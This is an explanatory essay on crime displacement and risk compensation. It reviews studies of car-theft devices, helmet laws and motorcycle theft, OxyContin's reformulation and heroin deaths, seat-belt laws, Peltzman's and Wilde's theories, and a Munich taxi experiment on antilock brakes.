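The program prevented 119 thefts a year and caused about 22 elsewhere, which offset 18% of the reduction. Thefts of the same models rose by 156% in states whose capitals were within 320 kilometers of a LoJack state's capital, and the changes further away were not statistically significant. Gonzalez-Navarro thinks this happened because of the trade in stolen parts. A garage that needs a Windstar door can't use one from another make, so thieves kept stealing Windstars, but in places where the cars couldn't be tracked.

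The evidence that thieves did not switch to other models is weaker than the evidence that they crossed state lines. If all 119 thefts had moved to other models in the same states, thefts of those models would have risen by only 3%, well within the margin of error. The estimate for those models is negative, which is weak evidence against such a switch. Gonzalez-Navarro also found no change in convictions for kidnapping or drug offences. Theft convictions rose by about 10% in LoJack states, but with only 28 observations the rise was not statistically significant. It could mean that car thieves turned to other kinds of theft, or that trackers helped the police convict them.

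The size of the offset also changed a lot between versions of the study. In the 2008 draft, Gonzalez-Navarro estimated that thefts of protected cars fell by 55% and concluded that most of the prevented thefts had moved to neighboring states. Both versions found an offset, but the 18% estimate deserves less confidence than its small standard error suggests.

The two countries differed in more than the visibility of the device. American buyers chose it individually, while Ford put it in every new car of a given model, and the police forces and markets for stolen cars differed too. But one detail of the Mexican program helps to isolate the effect of hiding who has protection. Owners got the first year of tracking free and then had to pay about $100 a year, and only 60% did. Thieves could not tell who had stopped paying. The program cut thefts by 51% in a car's first year and by 44% in its second,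 so most of the deterrence survived although four in ten cars had lost their protection. Thieves may not have known that owners could let the service lapse, but in that case, too, their lack of information protected the uncovered cars.

Ford had hoped the tracker would help sell more cars, but it didn't, and Ford ended the program in 2006. The LoJack company then offered the device to any car owner and expanded to every state. Gonzalez-Navarro expected this to spread the benefit more widely.

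### Steering locks on every car or only on new ones

Even if thieves can tell which cars are protected, a government can leave them no unprotected cars to steal instead by requiring protection on all cars. Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, describes how West Germany required an anti-theft device on new cars from July 1961 and on all cars by the middle of 1962. Manufacturers chose the steering column lock, which stops the wheel from turning without the key. In 1963, thieves took 20% fewer motor vehicles than in 1960.

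An earlier Home Office study had put the German fall at 63%, which was wrong because the German police counted motorcycles before 1963 but not afterward. The corrected figure of 20% covers both cars and motorcycles, so the immediate effect on cars alone is unknown. The number of thefts was back at its old level by 1970, but there were many more vehicles. The theft rate for cars and other four-wheeled vehicles kept falling through the 1970s, while thefts of mopeds and motorcycles kept rising.

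Britain introduced steering locks more slowly. Under a voluntary agreement, manufacturers fitted them to new models from 1970 and to all new cars from 1971, but owners did not have to add them to cars already on the road. The locks protected the cars that had them. New cars accounted for 20.9% of the thefts that researchers examined in 1969 and only 5.1% in 1973. Over the same period, the risk to older cars without locks nearly doubled, and total vehicle thefts rose by 42%.

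Car theft was already rising in Britain in the 1960s, so displacement can't explain the whole increase. But the agreement left older cars exposed, and these tend to belong to poorer people, who more often park on the street in high-crime areas. It therefore seems to have shifted some risk from people who could afford a new car to people who couldn't.

Webb finds signs that steering locks had a delayed benefit. By 1973 only 37% of London's cars had one, and researchers expected 81% to have one by 1980. The national car theft rate, which had been climbing, rose by only about a fifth between 1980 and 1990, while thefts from inside vehicles doubled. A growing share of stolen cars was also never recovered. People who took a car for a ride home usually abandoned it, so this suggests that casual thieves were giving up but professionals were not.

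### Engine immobilizers

An electronic immobilizer stops the engine from starting unless it detects the right key, which prevents hot-wiring. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) follows 24 models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. The device became standard in different models at different times between 1995 and 1998, which allowed the study to separate the immobilizer's effect from the effects of a car's age, its model and the calendar year.

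Immobilizers are invisible from the street, but Dutch thieves could make a good guess about which cars had them. License plates showed roughly how old a car was, and some models never had an immobilizer as standard equipment, such as the Peugeot 205, which the 206 replaced in 1998. Cars built just before immobilizers became standard looked much like the protected ones, and thieves stole fewer of them than of other cars without immobilizers. This fits the idea that looking like a protected car deters thieves, though the data don't allow a firm conclusion.

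Van Ours and Vollaard estimate a 72% gap in theft risk between cars with and without an engine immobiliser. They attribute 26 points of that gap to thieves turning to older cars, which leaves a net fall of 46%. These figures come from a model of the logarithm of the theft rate, so they only approximate percentages. Converted, they mean a fall of about 37% for protected cars and a rise of about 30% for older ones. The journal version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net fall of 40%.

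During the changeover, the effect on total theft depended on how many cars already had the device. If protected cars lose 37% of their thefts and the others gain 30%, total theft falls only once about 45% of cars are protected. This calculation is rough because the estimated rise for older cars is only weakly significant and probably changed over time. But Morgan and colleagues found something similar in England and Wales, Scotland, the Netherlands, Sweden, Australia, the United States and Canada. In the five years after an estimated half of vehicles had immobilizers, recorded thefts fell by 34–46% in all seven. In Australia, thefts kept rising until 2001, although immobilizers first appeared there in 1989 or 1990.

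Immobilizers took between 8 and 14 years to reach half of vehicles, because most governments required them only in new cars. Morgan and colleagues think that requiring them in all vehicles would have prevented more crime. They tentatively estimate that immobilizers account for between a quarter and a half of the drop in vehicle theft in England and Wales. Theft there began to fall in 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had an immobilizer, and at first it also fell sharply for cars without security.

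Other research supports the view that immobilizers reduce theft. *Reviewing the effectiveness of electronic vehicle immobilisation* found that 15 of 16 studies in four countries reported less theft, with larger falls for cars that were later recovered. Farrell's *The Great American Car Crime Decline* reports that theft of cars with immobilizers in the United States fell by 80% relative to a matched control group. Thieves switching to cars in the control group could have inflated that figure.

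In the Netherlands, the engine immobiliser cut theft about twice as much in the two cheapest market segments as in the others, and its effect on executive cars was not statistically significant. Professional thieves stealing cars to sell had more reason to find a way around the device than people who wanted a ride home. Some of them stole the key first, by breaking into the owner's house or robbing the driver. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing would call this malign displacement, although Morgan and colleagues found that only a minority of offenders made the switch. Van Ours and Vollaard still consider the device good value. It cost about €50 per car, or €1,500 per prevented theft, while each theft had a social cost of at least €5,000.

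### Keyless theft

Immobilizers kept most thieves out for about ten years, until some learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. Morgan and colleagues knew in 2016 that the reprogramming technology existed but saw little sign that many thieves were using it. They offered several possible reasons, such as the cost of the equipment or a shrinking number of car thieves. They were most worried by the possibility that word had not yet spread.

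Keyless entry has since given thieves another way into cars. Keyless cars unlock when they detect a radio signal from the owner's key fob, and thieves can copy that signal or extend its range. Auto Express' *Car owners warned as keyless thefts continue to soar* reports that 58% of car thefts in England and Wales in the year to March 2024 involved manipulating the signal, according to the official Crime Survey. This figure covers how thieves got into the cars and doesn't show how they drove them away.

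Vehicle thefts have risen well above their low point. Bodyshop Magazine's *Nearly 100,000 vehicle thefts reported in a year*, which uses the same survey, gives about 96,000 in the year to June 2025, up from 58,000 in 2016–17. Keyless theft is common enough to account for all of this increase of about two thirds, though some of those thieves would probably have used another method otherwise. The latest total was about 4,000 lower than the year before. ONS, the national statistics office, estimates that vehicle-related theft of all kinds, including thefts from vehicles and attempts, fell by 13% over the same year to about 649,000 incidents.

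Thieves have therefore undone part of the earlier gain, but probably not most of it. Vehicle crime in England and Wales in 2013–14 was 22% of its 1995 level, even though there were millions more vehicles on the road. If vehicle thefts had fallen by the same proportion, a rise of two thirds would bring them to a little over a third of the 1995 figure. Keyless theft also does less harm than burglary or robbery for the keys, because the thief can copy the signal from outside without entering the house or threatening the driver.

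## Closing off one route: German motorcycle theft and reformulated OxyContin

A determined thief can get around an immobilizer by taking an older car or stealing the key. Other measures also close off one route and leave others open, with widely varying results. When West Germany began fining motorcyclists who rode without a helmet, motorcycle theft fell by almost two thirds, with little sign that thieves turned to cars or bicycles. When the maker of the painkiller OxyContin made its pills harder to abuse, misuse of the pills fell by about 40%, but many users turned to heroin and total overdose deaths did not fall.

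### Helmet fines and motorcycle theft

Someone who steals a motorcycle on impulse rarely has a helmet with him, so a helmet law makes him easy to spot. Governments passed these laws to save riders' lives, and the effect on theft was a surprise. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, reported that motorcycle thefts in London fell by 24%, from 5,280 to 3,997, in the year after a helmet law took effect in June 1973. Dutch victim surveys recorded a similar drop after a 1975 law. Natarajan and Clarke (1994), in *Role of Helmet Laws in Preventing Motorcycle Theft in Madras, India*, reported fewer thefts in Madras too.

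West Germany offered a better test because its police kept detailed counts for each type of vehicle. The law required helmets on faster motorcycles from January 1976 and on slower ones from July 1978, but it set no penalty, and the theft rate did not fall. On-the-spot fines began in August 1980. Thefts per registered motorcycle then fell steadily, and by 1986 the rate was less than 40% of its 1980 level. Other kinds of theft rose by 21% over the same years, so a general decline in stealing can't explain the fall. Mayhew and colleagues had no comparison country without fines, but because the rate did not fall before 1980, it is hard to attribute the later fall to anything other than enforcement.

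Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, give the yearly counts, shown here in thousands. Many of the "motorcycles" were mopeds.

| Year | Motorcycle thefts | Car thefts | Bicycle thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 153.2 | 64.1 | 358.9 |
| 1981 | 143.3 | 71.9 | 410.2 |
| 1982 | 134.7 | 78.5 | 453.9 |
| 1983 | 118.6 | 82.2 | 415.4 |
| 1984 | 90.0 | 72.2 | 376.9 |
| 1985 | 73.4 | 69.7 | 337.3 |
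| 1986 | 54.2 | 70.2 | 301.9 |

Between 1980 and 1986, annual motorcycle thefts fell by about 99,000 and annual car thefts rose by about 6,000. Even if thwarted motorcycle thieves committed all the extra car thefts, only 6% of the prevented thefts would have moved to cars. Car theft had also risen by a similar amount in the seven years before the fines.

The years in between are less clear. In 1983 there were about 35,000 fewer motorcycle thefts than in 1980 and 18,000 more car thefts, so up to half of the prevented thefts could have moved to cars. But motorcycle theft kept falling after 1983, which should have increased displacement, and car theft fell too. Bicycle thefts rose by about 95,000 between 1980 and 1982, five times the fall in motorcycle thefts, so most of that rise must have had another cause, perhaps growing bicycle ownership. The later fall in bicycle theft is also hard to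 interpret, because household insurance stopped covering bicycles around 1983 or 1984, which gave owners less reason to report a theft, and better locks came on the market.

Mayhew and colleagues looked for displacement only to cars and bicycles. Other thefts rose by about 400,000 over the period, four times the number of prevented motorcycle thefts, so that rise could include some displaced thefts. The researchers thought this unlikely on rational choice grounds, since a man who mugs someone for the taxi fare home has to confront a victim and risks a much heavier sentence than a motorcycle thief. This argument is convincing for mugging but less so for shoplifting by a bored teenager.

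The thieves' motives may explain why so few switched. Mayhew and colleagues distinguished people who steal a motorcycle to sell it, keep it, joyride or get home. Someone who plans to sell it can bring a helmet. The fines mainly stopped joyriders and people trying to get home, and the size of the fall suggests that they had committed most of the thefts. For them, a car was harder to break into and start, and a bicycle was slow and not much fun. They could also go without. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had named cars as the most obvious alternative and also listed reasons thieves might not take them, so their account would have fitted either result.

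### A harder pill and more heroin deaths

OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, that Purdue Pharma introduced in the United States in 1996. The pill releases its dose over 12 hours, but people who crushed it got the whole dose at once, which made it attractive to abuse and much more dangerous. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the old pill and replaced it with one that is hard to crush or dissolve. People could still misuse the new pill by swallowing too many, but the most harmful kinds of abuse became much more difficult.

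In a national survey, self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after changing little for a decade. These national trends could have had separate causes, so two teams of economists compared states.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, reasoned that the new pill should matter most where misuse had been most common. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people aged 12 and over who misused OxyContin in a given year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. The team estimated

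$$Y_{st} = \alpha_s + \gamma_t + \delta_t \times \mathrm{Oxy}_s + \varepsilon_{st}$$

where *Y* is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state *s* and year *t*, and Oxy is the state's misuse rate before the change. The term *α* absorbs lasting differences between states, *γ* absorbs changes that affected the whole country, and *ε* is the remaining error. The team was interested in *δ*, the number of extra heroin deaths that went with each extra percentage point of earlier misuse in a given year, compared with 2009.

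Before 2010, *δ* was close to zero every year, so heroin deaths did not grow faster in states with a lot of OxyContin misuse. In 2011 *δ* rose, and it kept rising. In the main estimate, each extra point of earlier misuse went with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 by 2013 and a drop in misuse about 0.8 points larger. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 for every point of misuse that the new pill removed. A full point is more than the gap between Rhode Island and Illinois. For a more typical difference in earlier misuse between states, 0.23 points, the estimate is about 0.6 extra deaths per 100,000, which is still large compared with the 2010 national rate of about 1.

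Alpert and colleagues then estimated how heroin deaths would have changed if there had been no OxyContin misuse to displace. The national heroin death rate rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013, and they predicted a rise of only 21% without the reformulation. They concluded that the reformulation caused as much as 80% of the growth. This is best treated as an upper estimate because it relies on a hypothetical state with no earlier misuse, and no such state existed. The team found no significant change in total overdose deaths, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest increase or decrease.

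Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used monthly data to date the change. For each data series, they tested every possible turning point between 2009 and 2011 and chose the one where the trend changed most sharply. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to rise sharply in September. Shipments of seven other opioids showed no significant downward turn in that quarter, which suggests that the shock was specific to oxycodone.

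They also sorted states into four groups by whether oxycodone shipments and heroin death rates in 2008 and 2009 were above or below the median. They used the heroin death rate as a measure of how easy heroin was to buy. Heroin deaths accelerated in all four groups, most of all where both measures had been high. Up to the end of 2012, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew slightly faster than before in that group and more slowly in the other three.

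The most useful comparison is between the two groups with high oxycodone use. Both had many people who might switch to heroin, but combined deaths slowed significantly more where heroin had been scarce, which is fairly direct evidence that the supply of a close substitute affects the result. The earlier heroin death rate is an imperfect measure of supply, though, because it also reflects how many people were already willing to use heroin.

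Evans and colleagues say in their summary that a heroin death replaced each prevented opioid death. But their national test found only that the trend in combined heroin and opioid deaths had no significant break, so they could not reject one-for-one replacement.

### Cheap heroin, Florida's clinics and fentanyl

Heroin was becoming cheaper and easier to buy before 2010. Its price per pure gram fell from more than $3,000 in 1981 to less than $500 in 2012, and Mexican suppliers had expanded into suburbs and rural areas. Some medical researchers argued that the new pill was not the main cause of the heroin epidemic because heroin use was already rising. Alpert and colleagues replied that an earlier, gradual rise can't explain a sudden jump. They also found that changes in heroin prices were unrelated to earlier OxyContin misuse. Evans and colleagues calculated that a 1% cut in price would have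 had to raise demand by more than 15% for the small price fall between 2010 and 2012 to explain the extra deaths. Cheap heroin is better seen as part of the explanation, because without it people who gave up OxyContin would have had fewer alternatives.

States with high OxyContin misuse had smaller populations and a larger share of white residents than other states, and some had passed other drug laws. The estimates changed little when Alpert and colleagues controlled for population, unemployment and these laws. Misuse of prescription painkillers in general did not predict a rise in heroin deaths once they accounted for OxyContin misuse.

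Florida was a particular concern because its authorities closed many clinics that sold opioids freely, including to visitors from other states. The estimate was about the same when Alpert and colleagues left Florida out, and somewhat smaller when they also left out Kentucky and West Virginia. Most of the Florida measures took effect in the second half of 2011, after heroin deaths had begun to rise. Evans and colleagues found that by the end of 2014 heroin deaths had grown 3.5-fold in most states and 4.5-fold in the states whose residents had used the clinics most. They concluded that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the rise in those states.

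The hardest complication is fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times stronger than heroin. Deaths involving synthetic opioids rose steeply from late 2013, so fentanyl can't explain the turn in 2010. Because of that rise, Evans and colleagues ended their main analysis in 2012. When they added the later years, the rise in heroin deaths was much the same, but the slowdown in combined deaths shrank. That makes it less certain that the new pill saved lives even where heroin was scarce.

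*The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021), a follow-up by two of the three researchers from the 2018 study, extended the state comparison to 2017. It tested whether deaths might eventually fall as fewer people started misusing OxyContin and became dependent, much as steering locks had brought a delayed benefit as older cars left the road. Instead, states with more OxyContin misuse before the reformulation had larger increases in deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine, and in overdose deaths overall. Powell and Pacula think the new pill pushed people into illegal drug markets, which then grew and changed.

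According to NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*, annual overdose deaths rose by 27 per 100,000 between 2009 and 2017 in the ten states with the largest increases, and by less than 1 in the ten with the smallest. The new pill can account for only part of that difference.

The evidence for these later effects is weaker than the evidence for the heroin deaths up to 2013. Drug markets could have changed for other reasons over seven years, and fentanyl may have spread unevenly across the country. States with high OxyContin misuse already had higher death rates from synthetic opioids and cocaine before 2010. In the 2018 study, Alpert and colleagues used cocaine deaths as a check, expecting no clear link with OxyContin misuse. They found none up to 2013, but a link had appeared by 2017. Powell and Pacula read this as a spillover, since more than 70% of cocaine deaths in 2017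 also involved a synthetic opioid. It could also mean that drug markets in those states were getting worse for reasons largely unrelated to OxyContin.

### Close substitutes and worse ones

The two cases suggest that displacement depends on whether a close substitute is available and how strong the need is. Heroin has similar effects to oxycodone, and in much of the country it was cheap and easy to find. A person dependent on opioids can't simply go without, as a joyrider can. This fits the Bogotá researchers' idea that crime moves when the motive lasts. But need alone doesn't explain displacement, since people in states with little heroin presumably needed opioids just as much.

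The harm that the substitute does matters as much as the number of people who switch. As a rough guide,

$$\text{offset} = s \times h$$

where *s* is the share of prevented acts that people replace with the substitute, and *h* is the harm of the substitute relative to the original. In Germany, *s* was at most about 0.06 for cars by 1986. Even if stealing a car did three times as much harm as stealing a motorcycle, the offset would be less than a fifth.

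With OxyContin, the benefit could be canceled even if only a minority of the people who stopped misusing it switched to heroin. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of people who misuse painkillers die of an opioid overdose each year, against 0.5% of people who use heroin. That makes *h* about 3.3, so the offset reaches 100% once 30% of the people who stop misusing painkillers move to heroin, even if all the others quit drugs. The true threshold is probably higher, because people underreport heroin use in surveys, which makes the estimated death rate per user too high. In a small survey of OxyContin users in treatment, about a third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had chosen heroin. Only 3% had stopped abusing drugs. People in treatment are likely to have more severe addictions than other users, but the survey helps explain how misuse of one drug could fall by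 40% without a fall in total deaths.

Little substitution followed Britain's change to non-toxic domestic gas, even though the people concerned were in severe distress. The change was made to supply cheaper fuel, but the national number of suicides fell substantially and the fall lasted. The fall had several causes. But suicidal crises often pass, and many people who get through one recover, so a measure that gives someone time can save a life even though it does nothing about the causes of the distress. Anyone who is having suicidal thoughts can contact a local crisis line or the emergency services.

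Substitutes can also become easier to get after a measure takes effect. Alpert and colleagues chose to study OxyContin partly because only one company made it, so no rival could keep supplying the old pill. But heroin and fentanyl dealers could profit from the new customers. Nobody stood to profit in a similar way from giving German joyriders a substitute for motorcycles, and any displacement to cars had mostly faded by 1986. In the United States, the estimated harm grew with time. Research that followed overdose deaths to 2013 found no significant net change, while research that followed them to 2017 found an increase.

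## Seat belts, antilock brakes and driver behavior

OxyContin's reformulation gave many people who misused the drug a reason to look for a substitute, but car safety devices give drivers no such reason because drivers don't want to crash. They can still lead to risk compensation, and some of the extra danger falls on pedestrians and cyclists, whom the devices don't protect. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about how much of the safety benefit drivers offset by taking more risks. The evidence suggests that they offset little of it with seat belts and much more with antilock brakes, and that electronic stability control greatly reduced fatal crashes.

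### Peltzman's missing lives

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a stronger windshield, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without this equipment. The economist Sam Peltzman doubted this estimate and tested it in his 1975 paper "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation".

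In Peltzman's model, drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. Safety equipment makes each unit of intensity less dangerous, so drivers choose more of it, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. A driver therefore keeps some of the added safety and gives up the rest for, say, a quicker trip. The extra speed also endangers pedestrians, whom the car's padding doesn't protect.

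To measure the effect of the rules, Peltzman needed to know how many people would have died without them. Vrolix describes the method. He fitted an equation to the years before regulation, starting in 1947, that linked the death rate to six other things:

$$\ln D_t = a + b_1 \ln \mathrm{Cost}_t + b_2 \ln \mathrm{Income}_t + b_3 \ln \mathrm{Alcohol}_t + b_4 \ln \mathrm{Speed}_t + b_5 \ln \mathrm{Youth}_t + b_6 t$$

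*D* is the death rate in year *t*, Cost is the cost of having an accident, Youth measures how many drivers were young, and the last term is a time trend. He then put the values of these variables for later years, up to 1972, into the equation and compared predicted with actual deaths. If the equipment had worked as the engineers expected, actual deaths should have fallen well below the prediction.

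Sam Peltzman concluded that auto safety regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". In a Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016), he recalled that his research assistant "couldn't find any benefit". According to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), a sympathetic account, deaths of car occupants fell while deaths of pedestrians and motorcyclists rose. Accidents that only damaged property also became more common. But the shift from occupants to pedestrians appeared only in the figures over time, not in his comparison between states. In his booklet *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman described the evidence more cautiously as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

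Peltzman's result depends on the forecast, which rests on fewer than 20 annual figures and six explanatory variables. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976) objected that some of the variables were arbitrary, some were correlated, and important ones were missing. A reconstruction of the equations showed that small changes in the data or the variables could produce quite different predictions. The comparison between states also gave different results from the annual figures on important factors.

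Leon Robertson, a researcher on road injuries, argued in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) that the theory of driver behavior had no empirical support. Peltzman had used death rates that combined different kinds of road user, but motorcyclists' deaths can rise simply because more people ride motorcycles, whatever car drivers do. When Robertson took account of whether cars or motorcycles were involved and dropped proxy measures that he thought distorted the results, he found with the same model that regulation had reduced deaths. Pedestrian deaths had not changed.

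Later researchers with more data also found that the rules had saved lives. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model on a richer data set and found little or no compensation. Robert Crandall and John Graham extended the study period to 1981 and added variables such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars. Peltzman's claim that drivers offset the whole benefit therefore hasn't held up, although a smaller offset remains possible.

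### Seat-belt laws and the people outside the car

Seat belt laws allow a cleaner test of risk compensation than rules about equipment, because they took effect on known dates in different places. Wearing a belt lowers a driver's or front-seat passenger's risk of dying in a crash by 40 to 50%. Belts don't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so if belted drivers take more risks, pedestrian and cyclist deaths should rise.

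Several early studies found that deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose after seat-belt laws took effect. Andrew Harvey and James Durbin studied monthly casualties in Great Britain from 1969 to 1984, before and after the seat-belt law of January 1983. Casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin were cautious about the cause. In the United States, William Evans and John Graham estimated that belt laws cut occupant deaths by about 8%. In states with weak enforcement, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

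Even those increases would leave a large net gain. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 people outside cars died on American roads each year. An 8% fall in occupant deaths would save 2,800 lives a year. If deaths among everyone outside cars had risen by 14%, the largest of the increases, about 700 more people would have died each year, offsetting a quarter of the lives saved.

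Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, had better data than the earlier researchers. They collected data on belt use in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, mostly from counts by observers at intersections. New York's law took effect in December 1984, and by the end of the period every state but New Hampshire had one. Some laws allowed primary enforcement, in which police can stop a car just because someone isn't wearing a belt. Others allowed only secondary enforcement, in which police can fine people for not wearing a belt only after stopping them for something else.

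A simple comparison of belt use and deaths gives the wrong answer because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav showed how much this matters by estimating the relationship in three ways.

| Method | Change in occupant deaths when belt use rises by 10% |
|---|---|
| Comparison across states and years | +1.1% |
| Same, allowing for lasting differences between states | −0.5% |
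| Same, using only changes in belt use that the laws caused | −1.3% |

The last method uses the laws as an instrument, which means assuming that they affect deaths only by changing belt use. This is reasonable if the timing of the laws depended on politics. Cohen and Einav argue that it did, citing a government survey in which legislative agendas determined when the bills passed. They think the bias in the first method explains why some earlier researchers, including Garbacz in his later work on belts, found that belts didn't save lives or even increased deaths.

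Seat belt laws with secondary enforcement raised belt use by about 11 percentage points, and those with primary enforcement raised it by about 22. Each extra percentage point of belt use saved an estimated 136 lives a year. Raising national use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives, depending on the form of the equation, compared with the government's estimate of 5,536.

Risk compensation may not explain this gap. Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant effect of belt use on deaths outside the car, and limited data on the number of accidents led them to the same conclusion. Another explanation is that cautious people buckle up first. The people whom a law persuades may differ from those who already wore belts, and the most reckless drivers may ignore the law. Each extra percentage point of belt use would then save fewer lives than a laboratory crash test implies, even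 if nobody drove differently.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019, by which time another 21 states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary laws cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9%, while the effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the method. In the main estimates, the laws again had no detectable effect on deaths outside cars. But when populous states were given more weight, upgrading to primary enforcement was associated with more of these deaths in three of four versions of the analysis. The offset from deaths outside cars is therefore probably small, but nobody has shown it to be zero.

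Direct observations of driving have given mixed results. In Newfoundland, belt use jumped from 16% to 77% after a law, while it hardly changed in neighboring Nova Scotia, which had no law. Observers measured speed, gaps between cars, behavior at amber lights and left turns in front of oncoming traffic. The changes were similar in both provinces, except that Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways. But Vrolix reports that when Wiel Janssen had habitual non-wearers buckle up on a Dutch freeway, they drove faster, and in a follow-up study new wearers also tended to follow other cars more closely. Habitual non-wearers may well be the drivers who compensate most.

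### Wilde's target level of risk

Risk homeostasis, unlike Peltzman's model, implies a complete offset in the long run. Gerald Wilde, a Canadian psychologist, thought that people constantly compare the risk they perceive with a target level, the amount they will accept for the benefits of an activity. They act more boldly when the perceived risk is below the target and more carefully when it is above. People in this theory behave like a thermostat, which heats a room back to its set temperature after someone opens a window.

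On this view, better brakes or wider roads change how people travel but not how many of them get hurt. But Wilde thought governments could reduce accidents by lowering the target level of risk. He proposed rewarding safe behavior and drivers who had no crashes, and punishing unsafe behavior and drivers who crashed.

His favorite evidence came from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Drivers suddenly felt less safe, and deaths and injuries dropped sharply. As people got used to the new rule, the numbers returned to their old level, within about a year by one account and two by another. This is good evidence that people drive more carefully when they feel at risk. It is weaker evidence about how they respond to permanent protection, because the switch did not make Swedish roads or cars safer in the long run.

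Simulator studies have provided some support too. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, found that drivers more than made up for a change in risk on some behaviors. At Simon Fraser University in Canada, 24 people each drove four ten-minute sessions under different speed limits and penalties. With a higher speed limit and smaller speeding fines, they drove faster but had no more accidents. When an accident cost them two dollars instead of fifty cents, they had far fewer accidents, though they drove just as fast. Wilde would expect these results, but nobody can get hurt in a simulator, and a two-dollar penalty is a poor substitute for the danger of a collision.

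Most of the evidence against the theory comes from road statistics. In 1986 Leonard Evans, whose formula for user responses appeared earlier, compared the theory with traffic accident data and concluded that much evidence refuted it and none convincingly supported it. Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published a rebuttal in 1998. The critics' main point was that death rates had fallen a lot since safety measures were introduced, which should not happen if people always return to the same level of risk.

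Wilde replied that the answer depends on whether one measures deaths per kilometer or per person. Deaths per kilometer can fall because roads are safer or because people respond to safer roads by driving more. In the second case, the same number of people die each year while total travel increases. He thought road deaths per head of population were a better test, and pointed out that nobody judges electrical safety by electrocutions per kilowatt-hour.

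That is a fair objection to figures per kilometer, but deaths per head have fallen as well. In the United States the rate dropped by more than half between the start of regulation in the 1960s and 2012. Wilde could still say that Americans had come to accept less risk, but his theory includes no independent way to measure the target level of risk. If accidents stay the same, the target must have stayed the same, and if accidents fall, the target must have fallen, so no result could count against the theory. The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik made this objection in 2004, and Masliah (2018) summarizes it in a set of lecture slides, *Risk Compensation*.

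The narrower claim that equipment alone brings no lasting benefit can be tested, and the seat-belt results contradict it. A belt law doesn't reward careful driving or punish crashes, yet occupant deaths in states with primary enforcement were still about 8% lower after four or more years.

### Antilock brakes on taxis

When a driver brakes hard, the wheels can lock, and a car with locked wheels slides straight ahead even if the driver turns the steering wheel. An antilock braking system (ABS) keeps the wheels turning, so the driver can brake and steer at the same time. The benefit is greatest on wet roads. One analysis of past crashes predicted that putting ABS in every German car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

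Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, tested Wilde's theory on antilock brakes (ABS). A Munich taxi company had some cabs with ABS and some without, otherwise identical, and the researchers randomly assigned drivers to them. This ruled out the possibility that cautious people had chosen the safer cars, which is the main problem with comparing private owners.

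The researchers collected accident records from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. According to Wilde's account, they hid accelerometers in ten cabs of each type. Observers posing as passengers also noted how the driver drove on 113 trips, without knowing which type of cab they were in.

The cabs with ABS had slightly more accidents than the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The ABS drivers braked extremely hard more often, took corners more sharply, kept less accurately to their lane, drove faster and caused more traffic conflicts, meaning situations in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. The two groups again had similar accident rates in a further year of records, although the ABS cabs had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers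 compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safe and overestimating what the brakes could do.

In that further year the whole company had far fewer accidents. According to Wilde, it had started charging drivers for part of the repairs and threatening to dismiss those with the worst records. These penalties apparently reduced accidents more than changing the brakes did, as Wilde would have predicted. But the company introduced them for all its drivers at once, so there was no comparison group.

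The taxi experiment is the best evidence for risk compensation in driving because it shows both the lack of the expected safety benefit and the driver behavior that could explain it. But taxi drivers aren't typical. They spend all day on the road, so they learn quickly what new brakes can do, and they earn more money when trips are faster. A difference of 10 or 15% in severe crashes could also be hard to detect in a single company's records.

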